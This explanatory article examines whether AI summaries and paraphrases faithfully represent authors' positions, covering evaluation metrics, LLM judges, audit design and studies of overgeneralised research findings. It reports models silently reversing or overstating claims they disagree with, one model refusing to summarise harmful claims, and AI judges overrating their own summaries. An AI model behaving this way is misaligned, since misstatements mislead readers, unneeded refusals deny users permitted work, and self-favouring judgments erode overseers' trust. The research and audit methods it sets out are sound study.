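# Do AI summaries and paraphrases represent their sources' views faithfully?

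## What does it mean to represent a source's view faithfully?

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn a text into a shorter one that keeps its main content. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, now do most of this work. *Loss by Omission*, a Digital Orientalist essay on how AI tools handle a Buddhist text, points out that most email programs, websites and academic search pages now offer a summary at one click. A reader who skips the original relies on the summary for a true picture of both the world and what the author thinks. The second kind of reliance is the subject here. It fails when the reader is given a misstatement, which is a summary, paraphrase or quotation that gives a source a position it did not take.

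In March 2025, Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, found an error in an AI-generated question-and-answer section that the publisher, Elsevier, had added below the abstract of her paper. The paper, on radioactive particles at a British atomic test site, rested on 51 measurements, but the section gave the number as three. The software had apparently mixed up her methods with those of an earlier study she cited, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025). Williams-Hoffman said that she would throw out a paper in her field with only three samples, so an error about her evidence was enough to make her conclusions look worthless.

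### The parts of a position

A position has several parts, and a summary can misrepresent any one of them while getting the rest right. The claim is the proposition at issue. The stance is the author's attitude to that claim, from strong agreement through neutrality to strong disagreement (authors often state a claim in order to reject it). Strength is how firmly the author asserts the claim, and scope is the range of people, times and conditions it covers. The other parts are the reasons for the view and its holder, the person or body whose view it is. Strength and scope often depend on qualifiers, which are short words or phrases that limit a claim, such as "may", "in this sample" or "except".

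Suppose two economists, Ortega and Lind, write about a cigarette tax: "In our sample the tax probably reduced teenage smoking; we doubt it would work on adults." Their reason, given a line earlier, is that teenagers have little money and so feel a price rise more. Each summary below misrepresents one part of their view.

| Part spoiled | Summary | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
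| Claim | Ortega and Lind find that the tax probably kept teenagers in their sample from starting to smoke; they doubt it would work on adults. | The finding concerns who takes up smoking. (Teenagers who already smoked may just have smoked less.) |
| Stance | Ortega and Lind find that the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample, and they expect it to work on adults. | The two economists would support the tax as a way to reduce adult smoking. |
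| Strength | Ortega and Lind prove that the tax reduced teenage smoking in their sample; they doubt it would work on adults. | The effect on those teenagers is beyond dispute. |
| Scope | Ortega and Lind find that cigarette taxes probably reduce teenage smoking; they doubt they would work on adults. | The result covers other taxes and other teenagers. |
| Reasons | Ortega and Lind think the health warnings issued with the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample; they doubt the same would work on adults. | Persuasion did the work, so a campaign without a tax might do as well. |
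| Holder | The health ministry finds that the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in its sample; it doubts the tax would work on adults. | The finding comes from a government department with a policy to defend. |

All six read smoothly. The scope error is an overgeneralisation, a restatement that applies a claim more widely than the source did. Dropping "in our sample", changing the tense and replacing "the tax" with "cigarette taxes" were enough to cause it. The last is a misattribution, which assigns a position to someone who did not express it.

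*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade text against checklists, includes a checklist for summaries of conversations. It requires a summary to attribute each opinion to the right speaker, avoid reversing anyone's stance, and keep conditions and exceptions intact. If someone changes their mind partway through, the summary should present their final view as the outcome. It also should not present jokes, sarcasm, hypotheticals or reported speech as the speaker's own position. Summaries of written work can make similar mistakes. For example, if a philosopher spends three pages setting out an opponent's argument before attacking it, a summary can easily attribute that argument to the philosopher.

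### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

A quotation repeats an author's words, a paraphrase restates a passage in other words at roughly the same length, and a summary shortens it. Readers trust these forms differently, and in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much that trust differs. The journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson as saying that senior colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo". On the tapes of their interviews, he had said only that he was "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for them to be seen with him.

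The Court reasoned that readers generally take quotation marks to enclose the speaker's own words, and use those words to judge the speaker for themselves. Writers who quote get less latitude than writers who interpret an ambiguous source in their own prose. But the Court treated an altered quotation as false only if the change made a material difference to the meaning for a reasonable reader. Malcolm's "it sounded better" passed as a version of Masson's remark that he "just liked" a name, while the Court held that a jury could find a material change of meaning in the other five disputed passages. Justice White, who dissented in part, thought this test too generous, since a reporter unsure of the exact words can leave out the quotation marks. Libel law protects reputations, so it allows harmless inaccuracies that a careful scholar would still want to correct.

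The Court also noted that even an exact quotation can distort when it is out of context, which matters for summaries that copy. Extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, and abstractive ones use new wording. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on testing summaries with questions and answers, describes a range between them, from copying a whole sentence to copying an unbroken piece of one, selecting some of its words, joining pieces of several sentences, and eventually rewording freely. It found that factual errors became more frequent as the systems reworded more. Copying is therefore safer, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. "It would work on adults" appears word for word in Ortega and Lind's sentence, but they expect the opposite.

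### How a language model writes a summary

A language model does not cut pieces out of the source. It takes in the source together with an instruction to summarise, and it computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that could come first. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with that word in place. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these steps:

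P(summary | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × … × P(word n | source, all earlier words)

The source influences every factor, so the output is usually on topic. But no factor measures whether the finished sentence agrees with the author. The model generates even quoted passages this way, unless other software pastes them in. A summary of the Ortega and Lind sentence could naturally open with "The tax reduced teenage smoking", which is still grammatical without the original's "probably".

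Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, traced unfaithful summaries to training. Developers trained summarisers to give high probability to human-written summaries, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness, because a sentence can contradict its source and still be likely. The training examples were also imperfect, because many were journalists' introductions to BBC articles, and these introductions often contained true information that the rest of the article lacked.

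Maynez and his co-authors had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 of these articles for hallucinations, meaning text that the source does not support. Intrinsic hallucinations combine material from the source incorrectly, while extrinsic ones add material from outside it. For example, a summary of an article that named Sadiq Khan as a candidate's likely rival called him "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Those systems are long obsolete, so we can infer little about current models from their error rates, although current models still write one word at a time.

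### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even where the source is factually wrong. If Ortega and Lind made an arithmetical mistake and the tax did nothing, a faithful summary would still report that they think it probably worked. A summary that silently corrected them would be accurate about the tax but would misrepresent their view.

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful summary can include information that isn't in the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human judgments of faithfulness, counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in 2020 and favoured a looser rule that allows a summariser to add background knowledge if it is true. For example, one of their models correctly supplied the year of an election that the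 article had left undated. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found (additions not supported by the source) were wrong, which weakens the case for the looser rule. When a summary reports someone's opinion, even a true addition can mislead, because readers will attribute it to the author. A summariser can put any additions in a separate note.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a summary as faithful if it reports the source's claim unmodified, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The test uses 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template and a sober institutional tone, but one makes a claim the model agrees with and the other makes a conflicting claim. Since only the claim changes, a faithful summariser should do equally well on both. Every model did worse on the claims it disagreed with, by between 3.8 and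 32.3 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

The models failed in very different ways. Some weakened claims, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges". Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to summarise harmful or prejudiced claims, which is unhelpful but attributes no false view to anyone. A large version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed such claims without notice in 46.9% of cases, up from 6.2% before a stage of training in which developers steer a model towards preferred answers. The test documents present falsehoods as the conclusions of large studies. Few people ask for summaries of such documents, so these rates do not apply to ordinary articles. But a doctor's assistant recording what a patient believes, or a historian summarising a bigoted pamphlet, needs the fidelity that the test measures.

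### What a summary may leave out

Every summary leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on the summariser. The Digital Orientalist tested three AI tools on the first book of the *Milindapañha*, which leads up to a debate between a Greek king and a Buddhist monk. All three left out the only woman with an active part in the story, and ChatGPT also omitted the past-life connection between the king and the monk, a common pattern in Buddhist narrative. Readers of these summaries would learn less about the book, but wouldn't necessarily believe anything false about it.

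A summary can leave readers ignorant of details without giving them false beliefs. "Ortega and Lind studied a cigarette tax" omits nearly everything in the original but misleads nobody, because it follows from the original. "The tax probably reduced teenage smoking" keeps far more but is misleading, because dropping "in our sample" makes the claim stronger than the original. A writer short of space can therefore use a vaguer statement instead of cutting the qualifier, such as "Ortega and Lind have some evidence that a tax cut teenage smoking", which is nearly short enough for a headline.

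A summary can mislead even when the source supports every sentence in it. "Ortega and Lind think the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample" is accurate, but a minister who wants to tax all smokers would read it as encouragement, unaware that the economists doubt the tax would work on adults. An omission is harmful when it removes a speaker, reason or qualifier without which the position reads differently. The rule in *Averaging Bias* applies to one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect such omissions. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), a study of how AI summarises political views, scores the coverage of main arguments separately from faithfulness, but the two scores overlap because the instructions for scoring faithfulness also penalise a summary that omits a central argument.

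### Whose reading settles it?

Calling a summary unfaithful implies that the source's position was different, and there are three ways to determine what that position was. One is to ask what the author intended. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) argued that understanding a text means recovering what its author could have meant to communicate to the intended audience at the time. The words alone may not be enough. Skinner suspected that Plato and Hobbes made jokes that their contemporaries would have spotted but later scholars took seriously. However, nobody can inspect an intention directly, and editors of literary texts have long disagreed about how much weight to give it.

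Another standard, drawn from the reasonable reader in the *Masson* judgment, is what the text conveys to someone competent to read it. Anyone who has the source can apply this standard, but it holds authors to their accidental errors in wording.

The remaining standard is whether the author would endorse the summary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised this as a rule for critics and credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian (2014) reproduces the rule from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*, which says critics should restate their target's position so well that the target thanks them and wishes they had put it that way themselves. In the recorded lesson *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett admits that this is not always possible. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, adds that critics almost never follow the rule and that it is sometimes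 not worth following, but that it saves a lot of time for anyone trying to get a quick sense of a debate.

What authors meant, what they would endorse and what a competent reader would understand are usually the same. They differ when authors write something they did not mean, change their minds, or like a summary for the wrong reasons. If Ortega and Lind meant "older adults" but wrote "adults", intention and endorsement favour the narrower claim, while a competent reader sees only "adults". If Lind has since decided that the tax would work on adults after all, she may reject an accurate summary of the old paper. Skinner gives the real example of Locke, who in his thirties would have repudiated the political views he held in his fifties. Asking whether Locke would endorse a summary therefore means little without specifying when. Endorsement is also a weak guard against flattering exaggeration,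 since Ortega and Lind may be pleased with a summary that says they "prove" the tax works.

Authors can also judge summaries of their work too harshly. In late 2025 the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing, began to show AI-generated summaries of papers ahead of the authors' own abstracts, and reversed the order soon after authors complained. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026), a member of the library's board, thinks that authors who find no real error will still object to the phrasing once they know a machine wrote it, and that the same people are much more forgiving of summaries in fields they don't know. He acknowledges that his evidence is scattered social media posts. Many of the library's older authors also can no longer be reached to judge a summary, since one of the ACM's journals began in 1954.

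When the author isn't available, software can't easily judge a summary in their place either. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people wrote down an opinion on a public question and then rated how well an AI summary represented it. The summaries drew on other people's opinions, so a high rating means that the summary included a view like the rater's, which is a weaker endorsement than an author approving a report of their own words. The researchers also asked AI models to predict the ratings, and the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4.

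A competent reader's understanding of the source is therefore the best default standard for judging AI summaries. A third party can apply it whether the author is alive or dead, and most numerical measures of change in a position depend on it. The author's intention still matters, because a competent reader knows the genre, the audience and the likely jokes. An author's complaint is a reason to compare the summary with the source again, as anyone could do in Williams-Hoffman's case by opening the paper and counting the measurements.

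## How can a change in an author's position be measured?

Comparing a summary with its source by hand is slow. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one person can need over an hour to read a short story and evaluate a single summary of it. Researchers therefore often use automatic measures, which compare a summary with another text and produce a score. To check these scores, they calculate the correlation with people's ratings of the same summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

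### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. The reference is usually a summary written by a person, but researchers who don't have one use the source itself. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

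Suppose Ortega and Lind, the economists in the earlier example, had written "The tax is unlikely to work on adults." The table scores two summaries of that sentence. Each summary is eight words long, like the original, so its precision and recall are equal.

| Summary | Shared words | Precision and recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax is likely to work on adults. | the, tax, is, to, work, on, adults | 7/8 | 0.875 |
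| Adults would probably not respond to the tax. | adults, to, the, tax | 4/8 | 0.5 |

The summary that reverses the economists' view scores much higher than the one that preserves it. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, with scores of 0.71 and 0.14 respectively.

Measuring word overlap with the source helps catch some errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short AI-written descriptions of hotels. Word overlap correlated at 0.63 with human judgments of whether a description contained an error, better than most of the more complex methods they tried. This is plausible because a description with an invented river view will probably contain words that the source lacks. But a summary can reverse an opinion with hardly any new words. When Subbiah's team asked fiction writers to rate AI summaries of their own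 stories, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, correlated at only 0.18 with the writers' ratings for faithfulness.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore was designed to give credit for paraphrase. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs every word of the summary with the closest word in the reference, measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages the results:

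precision = average over summary words of (highest cosine with any reference word)

Recall is calculated the same way, starting from the reference words, and the two combine into an F1 as before. "Fewer teenagers smoked" can therefore score well against "teenage smoking fell". But opposites also tend to appear in similar contexts, so replacing "unlikely" with "likely" changes one word out of eight and may not change that word's vector much. Schmidtová and colleagues found that similarity scores stayed high whenever two texts shared a topic, and that small unsupported additions barely changed them.

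Entailment tests should handle the reversal better. A classifier takes a passage from the source and a sentence from the summary, and estimates the probability that the passage implies the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The results depend heavily on the classifier. On the hotel descriptions, an older classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.08 with human judgments, while a newer one with more training data reached 0.67. But even a perfect classifier checks only one summary sentence at a time, so it misses harmful omissions. If it also sees only one passage of the source at a time, it can pass a summary that attributes an opponent's argument to a philosopher.

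Measures based on question answering, such as the one in *FEQA*, generate questions from the summary. Software answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the share of answers that match. This works well for names, dates and numbers. Asking how many measurements Williams-Hoffman's paper rested on would have exposed the error in Elsevier's summary. The method works less well for stance, because a question such as "On whom is the tax likely to work?" could get the answer "adults" from the reversed summary and also, if the software misreads it, from the original sentence. Questions drawn from the summary also can't reveal what it omits.

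### Checking one claim at a time

A more recent approach uses a language model to split a summary into single claims and check each one against the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, and the list of unsupported claims shows where the errors are. But the splitting can also introduce errors. If "the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample" becomes "the tax reduced teenage smoking", the checker tests a claim the summary didn't make.

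The result also depends on what a summary is checked against. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used four tools that split summaries into claims and check them against outside knowledge, which tests factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the source. Human-written summaries scored higher on average than those of five recent models, by 0.04 to 0.13. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries of science papers fell below the models' average, because human writers more often add background on purpose. An audit of whether summaries misstate authors' views should therefore check claims against the source and count true additions separately.

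A score averaged over claims can hide an error in the most important one. For example, a summary with nineteen correct details and a reversed conclusion scores 0.95. On the short stories, a claim-level measure called FABLES gave the summaries of all three models an average of 0.99. But the writers gave their top mark for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of Llama 2's.

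An alternative is to fail any summary that contains an unsupported sentence. *Averaging Bias* found that human raters often pass summaries that are only mostly right, although many collections of human ratings are built on the assumption that raters follow this rule. Five AI judges checked each sentence of summaries from four such collections. In one collection, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed, compared with 2% to 14% in the others. An annotator then reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A measure may therefore correlate well with human ratings simply because it also passes summaries that contain unsupported sentences.

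### Comparing the balance of arguments

A summary can contain only accurate claims and still misrepresent how contested an issue was. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) measures this by representing a debate as a graph. The nodes are the provisions under debate and the arguments speakers make. An edge runs from an argument to each provision or other argument it supports or attacks. The researchers build one graph from the transcript and another from the summary, then compare how the provisions fare in each.

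Every node starts with a base score, which is 0.5 for provisions and 0.2 for speakers' arguments in their examples. The strengths of a node's attackers combine into a single number A, and the strengths of its supporters combine into S in the same way:

A = 1 − (1 − first attacker's strength) × (1 − second attacker's strength) × …

If A is at least as large as S: strength = base − base × (A − S)

If S is larger: strength = base + (1 − base) × (S − A)

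If a provision has two objections and one argument in favour, all unanswered, then A is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and S is 0.2. The provision's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.42, which counts as net opposition. A summary that drops both objections raises the strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the provision appears to have net support.

A simpler measure is the pro-con ratio, the share of arguments bearing on a provision that count in its favour, including objections to objections. Cunningham's team illustrate it with an invented debate of six arguments about two provisions. The first provision has a ratio of 0.25. One summary keeps four of the arguments but omits both attacks on that provision, so the ratio rises to 1.00 and a reader would think that nobody had objected. A second summary keeps only three arguments, yet leaves both provisions on the correct side of 0.5. The researchers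 write that it also preserves the ratios, but their table lists 0.00 for the first provision. A ratio of 0.25 requires at least four arguments, so no summary with three could match it, which makes the ratio a crude measure for short summaries.

They then tested Claude Sonnet's and the smaller Claude Haiku's summaries of two European Parliament debates. The four summaries had similar BERTScores, between 0.82 and 0.84, but only 19% to 53% of the provisions had a strength on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate. One provision, which called for a programme of better regulation to continue, had a strength of 0.47 in the debate and 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which had three arguments for the provision and only one remaining objection.

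These percentages probably make the summaries look worse than they are. Many provisions started close to 0.5, so a small change could move them across it. Sonnet's summary moved the regulation provision from 0.47 to 0.54, which counts as a failure. The formula also pulls the scores of long debates towards 0.5, because A and S both approach 1 as arguments accumulate. Forty arguments in favour and twenty against give a strength of 0.51, while a proportionate summary with four in favour and two against gives 0.62. The pro-con ratio would be the same in both. By that measure, Sonnet's summaries stayed within 0.02 of the debates on average, while Haiku's were more favourable to the provisions than the debates were, by 0.05 in one and 0.15 in the other.

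Building the graph also requires judgment. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither, with two coders for each pair. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders' scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, so even specialists often disagreed about what supports what. Claude Haiku, which built the graphs for the two debates, matched the final labels 68% of the time. Small differences between a debate and its summary may therefore come from labelling errors. The graph also does not record who made each argument, so tracking that requires scoring each speaker separately.

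### Language models as judges

The most flexible measure is a score from a language model, which compares the summary with the source according to written instructions and often explains its score. The model can recognise a paraphrase, and the instructions can cover any part of a position. The stance preservation rate, for example, measures only stance. But a model that misreads a source when summarising it can also misread it when judging a summary.

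The best recent AI judges agree with people fairly well. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn small sets of facts into sentences, a task that is easier to judge than summarising an argument. They compared AI and human marks for faithfulness on 108 held-out examples, using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76, Kimi K3 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview 0.35.

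A model used as a judge can agree with human annotators overall and still be biased in the comparison a researcher cares about. One study tested whether models write less faithfully when the input is false, by giving them some true facts and some that had been altered to make them false. On a five-point scale, Kimi marked the sentences based on false facts 0.05 points lower, while DeepSeek marked the same sentences 0.18 points lower. Kimi was also more generous than the human annotators, by 0.35 points on true inputs but only 0.16 on false ones. That 0.19-point gap is several times larger than the effect Kimi was supposed to measure. Studies of whether models misstate views they disagree with, like that of Zahraei and colleagues, need judges that people have checked both on views the models agree with and on views they disagree with.

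Judges also respond to features unrelated to content. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave small open models pairs of summaries with the same meaning but different wording. When asked simply for a verdict, the judges almost never declared a tie. The researchers also attached false labels identifying which summary a language model had written, then revealed the true ones, and the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Padding and a more assertive tone also influenced them. The effect of tone is a particular problem here because a judge that favors confident prose may rate a summary higher for dropping "probably", even though that changes the strength of the author's position.

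The judges did considerably better when they had to write down quoted evidence before giving any score. They recognised 82% to 94% of the ties, and changed their verdicts after the labels were corrected in only 5% to 22% of cases. Telling them only to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them more vulnerable to padding and tone than they were without those instructions. Larger models may behave differently.

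Models also judge their own work differently from other models' work, although not always favourably. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 underrated its own. Having people review a model's verdicts does not fully solve the problem. In an earlier dataset, annotators saw a label suggested by one model, and 95% of their incorrect labels matched the suggestion. Min's team instead showed annotators arguments for and against each sentence, and the resulting labels were 93% accurate when measured against two experts' judgements, compared with 80% in the earlier dataset.

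Training a judge for a specific task can also help. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* trained a small model on participants' ratings of opinion summaries. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with ratings left out of its training, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still far too weak to determine whether a particular person's view came through.

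### Asking the author

Authors can also judge summaries of their own work, which catches errors that depend on what a passage was meant to convey. Subbiah and colleagues recruited nine skilled writers, who supplied 25 stories that had never appeared online and rated AI summaries of them from 1 to 4. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" was meant to tell the reader that the narrator dies on a mountain, but the summary described the narrator as having decided to stay at the summit. Word counts would not reveal this error, and AI judges of the time were far too lenient. Claude 2.1 gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. These models are now obsolete, but the gap shows how much a judge can miss when the meaning is implied.

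Researchers have also rated summaries of their own work. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, one author of each of five papers rated ChatGPT's summaries from early 2023 without knowing that AI had written them. This avoids the problem Nelson described, of authors objecting to a summary because a machine produced it. The average rating was 3.9 out of 5. One summary linked wellbeing to cardiovascular disease, when the paper had linked it to the *risk* of cardiovascular disease. An average from only five papers is weak evidence about ChatGPT in general, but the example shows that a summary can score respectably and still lose an important qualifier.

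Authors are poor judges of what they left out of their text. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) reviews psychological research on the "illusion of transparency", in which speakers overestimate how visible their intentions are and so give listeners too little information. An author may therefore blame a summary for missing a point that no competent reader could have found in the text.

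Authors can also be lenient when they judge summaries of their own work. Subbiah's writers later highlighted an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries to which they had given the top mark, "everything is correct in relation to the story." Co-authors may also disagree with each other. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) asked co-authors to rank their joint papers by scientific contribution and found that they disagreed about 32% of the pairs. Those rankings concern quality rather than meaning, but Ortega and Lind could just as easily disagree about how firmly they had meant to rule out an effect on adults.

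### Designing an audit

An audit should take a random sample of the summaries that people actually read, and include enough difficult cases, such as summaries of texts that criticise someone else's view. If errors are rare, the sample needs to be large. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no errors of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. So if none of 100 sampled summaries reverses the author's position, the true reversal rate could still be 3%, which would misrepresent many authors in a product with millions of readers.

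Raters should see the summaries in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. Liu and colleagues did this with one human summary and five AI summaries of each source, and had three people rate every set. They also asked about each quality separately. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale, but raters found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. A single question about which summary is better would have hidden this difference.

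Blinding doesn't help if the raters are careless. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on crowd workers to mark errors in hotel descriptions, and only 24% of the workers passed two simple attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error. To judge whether an author's position has changed, it is better to pay a smaller group of raters who know the subject. If AI judges do most of the rating, the auditors should compare their ratings with those of the human raters on examples that weren't used to write the judges' instructions. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, DeepSeek's kappa was 0.56 on the examples used to refine its instructions but only 0.35 on new ones.

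The human-written baseline matters because people misreport sources too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a check of fifteen claims about cited sources in a draft whose author had read the papers and was not in a hurry. Five failed, four of them because they were broader than the evidence. This is one small case, but finding the same failure rate in AI summaries would not show that AI was worse than people.

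Errors should also be graded by severity. Schmidtová's team graded 60 of the marked passages by their likely effect on the business and found that 32 were harmless, 26 had a low or medium impact, and two were likely to lead to compensation claims or serious damage to the company's reputation. An audit of authors' positions could grade errors by what a reader would wrongly believe. The most serious errors would be putting an author on the wrong side of a question and crediting them with someone else's view. Dropping a "probably" would usually be less serious, unless a reader might act on the claim, and slips that don't change the position would matter least.

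Finally, the audit should count distortions and omissions separately. To measure omissions, Min and colleagues list a source's key facts in advance and check how many a summary contains. In English, 87% of Gemma 2's sentences were faithful, compared with 86% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. But Gemma's summaries covered only 37% of the key facts and Gemini's covered 55%, a difference that a faithfulness score alone would not have shown. To apply this method to an author's position, the auditors would list the stance, the main reasons and the important qualifiers before reading any summary. For Ortega and Lind, the list would include "in our sample" and the doubt about adults.

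## Do AI summaries of research claim more than the researchers did?

Several leading AI models tested in 2026 made research findings sound firmer or broader than the researchers had. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and asked them to report each one as *The New York Times* might. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings more certain and 20% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% more certain and 24% less, while GPT-5.4 made 15% more certain and 31% less. A newspaper style encourages confident wording, but five smaller or older models also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings when asked only to paraphrase them.

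The same five models also worked on 500 whole abstracts, in tasks that included summarising them. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. The tendency to increase certainty is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because Belem's team have not yet checked the judge against people on whole abstracts. On single sentences, people agreed only weakly with each other about which version was more certain, although the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

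In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers too recent for the models to know. In 43 cases, the answers presented an earlier paper as having answered the question, or all but one key part of it. A separate check of the papers found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When the models checked the cited papers one at a time, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions, so they could read the papers correctly but still overstated them in their answers. AI models did all the grading. The error rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because few earlier papers could have come close to answering questions this new.

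### The test by Peters and Chin-Yee

The largest study of whether AI summaries broaden research findings is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders checked the originals and the summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion. One kind is the generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

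| Shift | Original | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific group to generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
| Description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs |

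A third researcher, who did not know which texts were summaries, recoded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many more summaries than abstracts contained one, so a perfectly faithful model would score about 0.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
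|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% covers LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek across all the prompts. The Claude models did best as a group, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better than ChatGPT-4.5. Models also narrowed some conclusions, but much less often than they broadened them. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed 3.

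Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of the full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new studies for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that a summary has one divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries had one, a little over twice the experts' share.

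### Prompts and temperature

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble how people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more, but they haven't tested this. A more specific instruction seems to help. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. In the newspaper task, this cut the share of findings with altered certainty from 64% to 42%, and the remaining changes were split about evenly between increases and decreases in certainty.

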